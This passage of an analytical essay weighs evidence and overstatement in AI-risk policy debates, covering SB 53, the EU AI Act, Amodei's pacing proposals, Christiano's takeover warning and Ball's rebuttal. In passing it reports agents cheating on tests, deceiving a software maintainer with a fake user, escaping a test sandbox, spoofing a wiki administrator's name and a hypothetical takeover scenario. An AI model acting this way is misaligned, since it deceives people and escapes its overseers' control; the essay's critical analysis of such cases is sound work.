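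Democracies sometimes put the burden of proof on the person who creates a risk. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress began requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. But Congress already had clear evidence of harm when it acted. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an extinction risk, it may be too late.

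If a government must justify its measures with reasons that the people affected could be expected to accept, some measures are harder to justify than others. Reasonable people reject particular estimates of extinction risk, but few can deny that the danger is uncertain. A government can cite that uncertainty to justify requiring companies to test their models and publish the results. To ban downloadable models, it needs a reason that the people who rely on them could also be expected to accept, such as evidence that a model has helped criminals attack hospitals.

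### Evidence-based policy and its pitfalls

Many researchers say that AI policy should follow the evidence, but they disagree about what governments should do while evidence is scarce. Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, Narayanan among them, defended evidence-based policy in the journal *Science* in 2025. They wanted governments to act in the meantime by encouraging testing before release, requiring more openness from companies, monitoring harms after release, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. In a related 2024 proposal, Bommasani and others suggested deciding in advance which findings would trigger which policies.

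In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agreed that evidence is indispensable but warned that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some dangers. Companies control much of the relevant information, and researchers tend to study what they can easily measure, so a lack of evidence may reflect who has done the research and what they could see. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues concluded that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and listed 15 ways to do so.

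The tobacco comparison is a fair warning, but it comes from picking cases in which the danger turned out to be real. People who asked for more evidence about polywater, the substance that supposedly threatened the Earth's oceans, were right. The tobacco companies were wrong to demand more evidence while hiding some of their own. One test of such a demand is therefore whether the people making it are willing to help produce the evidence. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, published an article titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". A firm that takes this position is more credible if it also supports mandatory testing and disclosure.

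Both groups favour rules that produce evidence. Their disagreement matters more for measures such as blocking a release. These measures will do great damage if the danger is not real, but they cannot wait for years of research if it is.

### How slow science is

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, was more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share her fears about AI. She compared science to a court, which may exclude a rumour about the defendant's whereabouts even if it is informative. Scientists have similarly strict rules about what counts as evidence, so they often reach the truth long after some individuals do. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about 80 years before scientists reached a consensus. But the strict rules also allow people who start with very different opinions to accept the same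 result.

Cotra thought that governments that relied less on science would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules. But she also thought there was a serious chance that strict scientific standards would get people killed by AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it.

Her example was METR's trial with experienced programmers, who worked more slowly when they could use AI tools from early 2025. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out and others changed what they worked on, because they did not want to do their usual tasks without AI. Those who remained were no longer a fair sample. The programmers' reluctance to work without AI does not show that the new tools made them faster, because the programmers in the first trial had also believed, wrongly, that AI was speeding them up.

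Cotra still hoped that scientists could agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time. They no longer have to guess whether people will connect AI agents to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and they have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that a leading AI conference should build such agreement.

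An American judge can order a factory to stop releasing a chemical until the trial, without first finding that the chemical is harmful. The judge considers how strong the case looks, whether the harm would be irreparable, how badly the order would hurt the factory, and what the public interest requires. The order lapses if the claim fails. A government could similarly restrict access to a new AI model for a few months, provided it commits to a date for hearing the evidence.

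### Foreseeable risk in law

Legislators have to put these standards into words. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that the governor signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

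In negligence law, a harm can be foreseeable if a reasonable person would have expected that general kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. If courts read SB 53 this way, "evading control" could cover a general kind of risk even if nobody can describe how it would unfold. A gradual loss of control over institutions would probably fall outside the statute's definition because it is not a single incident.

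The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm does not have to involve a minimum number of deaths or result from a single incident. The accompanying code of practice refers to the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and calls for companies to consider trends in AI research. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the code favours interpreting its commitments by their purpose because AI develops so quickly.

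SB 53 and the European code also differ in what a company must do about a foreseeable risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, but it largely lets them choose what level of risk is acceptable. Companies that sign the European code also write their own criteria, but they promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If tests leave the danger unresolved, they must be able to justify going ahead, whereas SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they deal with such cases.

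### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that the leading companies were free to do so. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that safety was the companies' responsibility. But a company that slows down alone may only lose its lead, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

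At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside laboratories, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that he wanted a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. These measures differ greatly in cost, so they need different amounts of evidence:

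| Measure | Main cost | What supporters need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, tests and audits | Staff time and fees | The danger is credible and tests can reveal something about it |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Less secrecy and more chance of leaks | Companies have important evidence that outsiders cannot see |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Slower progress | AI is speeding up AI research, and people will use the time to check the new model |
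| Power to block training or release | Lost benefits and more state power | Evidence about the particular model, which the company can challenge |

Supporters can probably already justify the first two measures. Current models cheat on tests and have skills that their developers cannot fully assess, and Anthropic's redactions show how much outsiders cannot see. The case for the wait is less certain, because evidence from Anthropic and Google differs on how much AI is speeding up research. If a new generation takes six months to develop and the wait delays all of that work, each generation would take a third to a half longer. The real delay could be much shorter, since researchers could carry on with the older model. A general estimate of extinction risk is not enough to support the power to block a model, and the law would have to specify what findings justify using that power.

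In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic's standards were still woefully inadequate. He complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good choices can make the risks very small. That claim of safety needs evidence as much as a claim of danger does. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI came closer to accepting that burden. According to VandeHei and Allen, they proposed requiring laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

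Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but small companies cannot. The arithmetic supports him if the law covers every company, since compliance costs of $10 million a year are 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $20 million. In October Sacks had criticised a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as conceding that some of its ideas "could be reasonable" for true frontier companies. A startup that uses a hundredth of that computing power today, and doubles it every year, would exceed the threshold in under seven years.

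Legislators can answer much of this objection by exempting small companies. SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But small models can be dangerous too, as VandeHei and Allen noted, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Requiring a cheap initial test for every model, and expensive duties only for those that show a dangerous skill, would target the danger more closely than exempting companies by size.

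In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised the related worry that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it does not show that his proposals are wrong. Some of them would also leave Anthropic more exposed to lawsuits and stricter state laws. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass such laws and opposing immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply with regulations. Anthropic (2026) had taken the same position on immunity in June.

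The question may soon reach Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). If legislators use one company's unpublished tests to decide when its rivals must stop, Sacks's charge would be fair even if the tests were accurate. They could avoid this by using independent evaluators and giving every affected company the right to see and dispute the findings.

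## Overstatement and how to recognise it

An overstatement is a conclusion stronger than its support warrants, whether it asserts danger or safety. Even when independent evaluators have established what a model did in a test, people can conclude more from the result than it supports. An overstatement may still turn out to be true. For example, a laboratory that calls a model harmless after ten tests has overstated its case even if the model never harms anyone.

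### Marks of overstatement

One common sign of overstatement is treating an outcome as likely because it has not been ruled out. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) recounts that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence permanently to building a perpetual motion machine, because its software would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more. This is a reason to think that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but showing that a catastrophe is likely would also require showing that some bug will probably be fatal before anyone fixes it. Reassuring arguments can overstate in a similar way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. That makes it plausible that they will find some for AI, but they may not find them in time if the first serious failure is permanent.

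People also appeal to ignorance only against claims they oppose. A minister might reject a forecast of mass unemployment because nobody can predict AI, then promise that AI will add 2% a year to economic growth. A campaigner might dismiss a model's good test results because tests can't show how future models will behave, then cite bad results from the same tests as a warning about future models.

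An argument overstates its case if it counts every possible result as support. One example is the argument that a model which misbehaves in a test is dangerous, and that a model which behaves well is dangerous and hiding it. Models do sometimes recognise tests, so good behaviour may be only weak evidence of safety, but it must be some evidence if misbehaviour is evidence of danger. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and dangerous models misbehave in 40% of tests and safe ones in 5%. Misbehaviour in one test raises the chance of danger to 67%, and good behaviour lowers it to 14%. A company makes the same mistake if it treats every good result as proof of safety and every bad one as a fault in the test.

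False precision can come from averaging. David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism, told Pierson and Gibert in *#18 David Thorstad* that when people estimate something tiny, whoever thinks it isn't tiny dominates the average. If nine people put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and one puts it at 30%, the average is 3.009%. That figure looks precise, but nobody in the group believes the chance is close to 3%.

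When a testable claim fails, its supporters may replace it with a less testable one. Someone predicts that chatbots will let beginners grow viruses and, after a trial finds little effect, says that AI is making biological attacks easier in ways no trial can detect. Someone else says that AI will never reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and, after it does, says that it has no real understanding. Changing one's mind after a failed prediction is reasonable, but the new claim needs its own evidence.

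### Regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad accuses longtermists of making such a retreat on a large scale. He calls it "regression to the inscrutable", meaning that they "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". He told Pierson and Gibert that researchers had examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and found each unlikely to kill everyone. In his view, longtermists should then have lowered their estimate of the total risk, but they instead attributed most of it to engineered pandemics and future AI, where there is much less evidence.

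Leah Pierson, one of the interviewers, suggested a defence. Scientists can measure asteroids well enough to show that they are unlikely to wipe out humanity, so any serious danger that remains must lie where measurement is difficult. Thorstad agreed that *if* the risk of extinction is substantial, most of it must come from sources that are hard to evaluate. But this argument only shows where a substantial risk would come from, and the actual risk could still be very small.

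Suppose a person gives each of ten independent threats a 2% chance of causing extinction, for a total of about 18%. If scientists then rule out eight of them, the total should fall to about 4%. To keep it at 18%, she would have to raise the chance for both remaining threats to nearly 10% each, although she has learned nothing new about either.

Sophie Gibert, the other interviewer, compared this to a book whose author believes every sentence but admits there must be a mistake somewhere. A reader who knows that one of fifty sentences is false, and finds that the first 49 are true, can conclude that the last is false. A reader who doesn't know this should take the 49 true sentences as a reason to trust the last one. Thorstad thought longtermists were like the second reader, because they have no independent evidence that a catastrophe is coming this century.

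He went further and argued that estimates for the remaining threats should also fall heavily. A low risk from asteroids is not by itself evidence about AI, so his argument needs another premise, perhaps that the same people have raised one false alarm after another. Suppose these people are equally likely to be good judges, whose alarms are sound half the time, or poor judges, whose alarms are sound one time in 20. Before any of their alarms has been checked, each has about a 28% chance of being sound. After five have proved false, the next has about a 7% chance.

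Thorstad's example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once feared that self-replicating nanobots would kill everyone and founded an institute to build a superintelligence that could stop them. Yudkowsky now warns that a superintelligence would kill everyone. This reversal is a fair reason to give less weight to his confidence, but it has little bearing on evidence that other people can check, such as Geoffrey Irving's observations about how models exploit their graders.

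The gravest dangers may also be the hardest to test, because a model that could deceive its developers would be both more dangerous and harder to test than one that couldn't. Someone who relies on this argument should look for indirect signs, such as whether models behave differently when they seem to believe that nobody is watching. Someone who keeps evidence secret should likewise offer another way to check it. Thorstad said that when he asked for a detailed argument that a pandemic could end humanity, effective altruists told him it was too dangerous to share, and that one leading figure didn't answer when he asked why they hadn't told the CIA. Some biological details are dangerous to publish, but a trusted outsider could still check them.

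### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but released only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI had impressive samples, some picked from several attempts, but had not measured how much the model would help a propagandist. It said it was not sure that withholding the model was right and called the decision an experiment, but many headlines said the model was too dangerous to release.

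OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Two computer science graduates published their own replica of the full model in August, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic had measured the ability it was worried about, which was finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. In a test on the Firefox browser,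 the model produced working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts.

These results supported the claim that the model could find and exploit flaws, but did not show that it could defeat a well-defended company, because the Firefox test left out some of the browser's protections and nobody was defending the simulated network. Outsiders could not check most of the flaws at first, since Anthropic kept the details secret until programmers had fixed them. Later that month Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released a version that fixed 271 flaws the model had found. The security company AISLE reported that much smaller models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, but AISLE had given them the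 relevant code, which made the task easier than searching a whole program.

The lack of known harm from GPT-2 does not show that OpenAI was wrong to wait. The model may never have been dangerous, people may have misused it without being noticed, or the delay may have helped. Similarly, a quiet year after the Mythos announcement would not show that Anthropic had exaggerated, because its partners were repairing flaws in the meantime. Based on what each company knew at the time, Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI, which had little more than a plausible story. That may have been enough, since a staged release had few drawbacks and was easy to end. People who cite GPT-2 as proof that AI companies always exaggerate the danger of their models are themselves overstating, because one cautious decision about a weak model is little evidence about a strong one.

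### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and an individual could no more stop them than stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

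Christiano said it was hard to say what "high" meant, but that if development went as fast as possible, a takeover within three years would be something like a coin flip. In September, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026) had put the overall risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs meant to convey the size of the problem, not as the product of a precise model. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His September figure of 4% roughly fits that description, so it is unclear how far his estimate had moved.

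News coverage made his claims stronger. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned a rough comparison into a figure. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, shortened three years to about one and left out the condition about speed, writing that a coin toss might be the best odds available "over the next year or so".

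*AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than people had in the previous decade, and that the same could happen in AI research. He conceded that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano's evidence about motives. Training rewards models for high scores, and in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent published malicious code and invented a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. According to Constantin, Christiano also said on Patel's podcast that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He feared that if companies slowed down for safety, a rival country could steal their methods and race ahead.

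*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario Christiano described, in which a swarm of agents takes control of its own company, copies itself, takes over the internet's infrastructure and overthrows the government. The scenario makes the danger easier to examine but does not show how likely it is. The argument also has two gaps. A surge in mathematics does not establish that AI research will accelerate enough to produce a superintelligence within three years, and agents that cheat to complete a task may not be willing or able to seize power and keep it.

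His numbers are at least consistent with one another. He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and thought no current method had better than even odds of keeping it under control. Multiplying a third by a half gives about 17%, which fits his remark that the risk at full speed is significantly above 10%, but both inputs are personal judgements.

Another claim from the lecture needs more support than he gave it. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the audience an "AI accident" was the most likely way for most of them to die. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If it still caused a quarter of the deaths not caused by AI, an AI accident would be the more likely cause only if its probability was above 20%. His September estimate was a 15% risk of *takeover* over three years, and not everyone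 would die in a takeover, so the claim depends heavily on the risk in later years.

He can justifiably say from the evidence that companies may soon automate much of AI research, that nobody has a reliable way to control what might result, and that a takeover within three years is a serious possibility. "High risk" is a fair description if it means higher than anyone should accept, but not if it means that a takeover is likely. His request to companies depends less on the exact figure. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that he wanted them to slow down now, by not training bigger and smarter models, until they had the means to slow down safely later.

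### Ball's dismissal

Two months earlier, the science writer Philip Ball had argued almost the reverse. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) responded to Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10% or more. Ball claimed that such fears distract people from fraud, child abuse imagery, copyright violations and deepfakes, which need urgent legislation.

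Ball had two main pieces of evidence. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a sealed test environment and got into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball thought anyone could have made up that story without inside knowledge. He quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explained that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She thought the engineers could have switched the model off at any time, had they been paying attention. Ball also complained that nobody had asked how Hubinger arrived at his number, which seemed "plucked out of thin air".

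Ball is right that journalists should ask where a number comes from. But weak answers in interviews don't show that the danger is a fantasy, because other people may have better answers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger himself, writing as evhub (2025), had explained why he was very worried about future models even though he thought most current ones were pretty well aligned. His reasons don't establish the specific figure of 10%, but they do give some basis for worry.

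Mitchell's explanation doesn't remove the worry either, because a company that fails to notice an escape has a control problem whatever the cause. Someone can reject talk of rebellious machines, as Ball does, and still be concerned. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls the word "rogue" unhelpful but counts three major incidents in which agents evaded containment. In one, OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki to use as a message board and imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

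Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" also requires evidence that legislators would have done more about fraud and deepfakes without it. Thorstad believes they would have, and told Pierson and Gibert that lobbying over extinction had produced a backlash against all AI regulation. That is possible, but neither he nor Ball measured it.

Ball's evidence supports narrower claims that Christiano could accept: many public estimates of extinction risk are given without a method, the Hugging Face incident depended on human carelessness, and present harms warrant laws now whether or not the larger fears are sound.

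### Motives

Ball believed that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, and he did not think that people who predict doom were merely marketing their products. But he noted that alarm can help sell a technology, since one that could end civilisation must be powerful. Alarm may also bring funding to safety researchers and readers to journalists. Companies that want to avoid regulation have a reason to call the danger speculative.

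Wilkins argued that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines his position, and asked why people who believe such warnings don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". Even if Christiano were insincere, he could still be right. He could also be sincere and think he can reduce the danger more from inside, which is the reason he gave for joining. Some readers of Christiano's statement suspected the opposite, that the board seat would stop him from criticising OpenAI frankly. He told them that he owned no OpenAI shares.

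A speaker's motive affects how much evidence their claim provides. If a company would call its new model frighteningly capable whether or not it was, the announcement alone is no evidence that it is. Outsiders have to look at something the company could not easily fake, such as the flaws Mozilla repaired. A claim that goes against the speaker's interests or earlier opinions deserves somewhat more weight. Christiano asked companies, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms for now, and according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. Both facts add some weight to his claim, but they do not fill the gaps in his argument.

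### What opponents disagree about

Christiano and Ball agree that OpenAI's security failed but disagree about what such failures will lead to. The study by Koçak and colleagues, first published in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, suggests that this pattern is common. They used AI models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between 2018 and early 2026. Two models independently extracted each guest's conclusions and premises, and a third combined their work. The models also labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and added premises that the speaker had left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

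The researchers then paired every optimistic argument about extinction with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The researchers used models to identify the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. Of these, 40% were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about value judgements, although current facts made up about 39% of the premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

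Forecasts accounted for an even larger share of the root disagreements in disputes about jobs, at 48%. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in disputes about AI companions, because people disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but that sample was too small to be sure.

The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, let alone of the public, and most of the paired speakers never debated each other. A conversation might have cleared up some of the contradictions or revealed new ones. The study also did not assess whether anyone's premises were true. But speakers stated 91% of their factual premises openly and left about a third of their causal claims unstated, which suggests looking for missing steps among the causal claims. A reader checking a conclusion for overstatement should therefore ask what is supposed to cause what, even when all the facts in the argument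 are correct.
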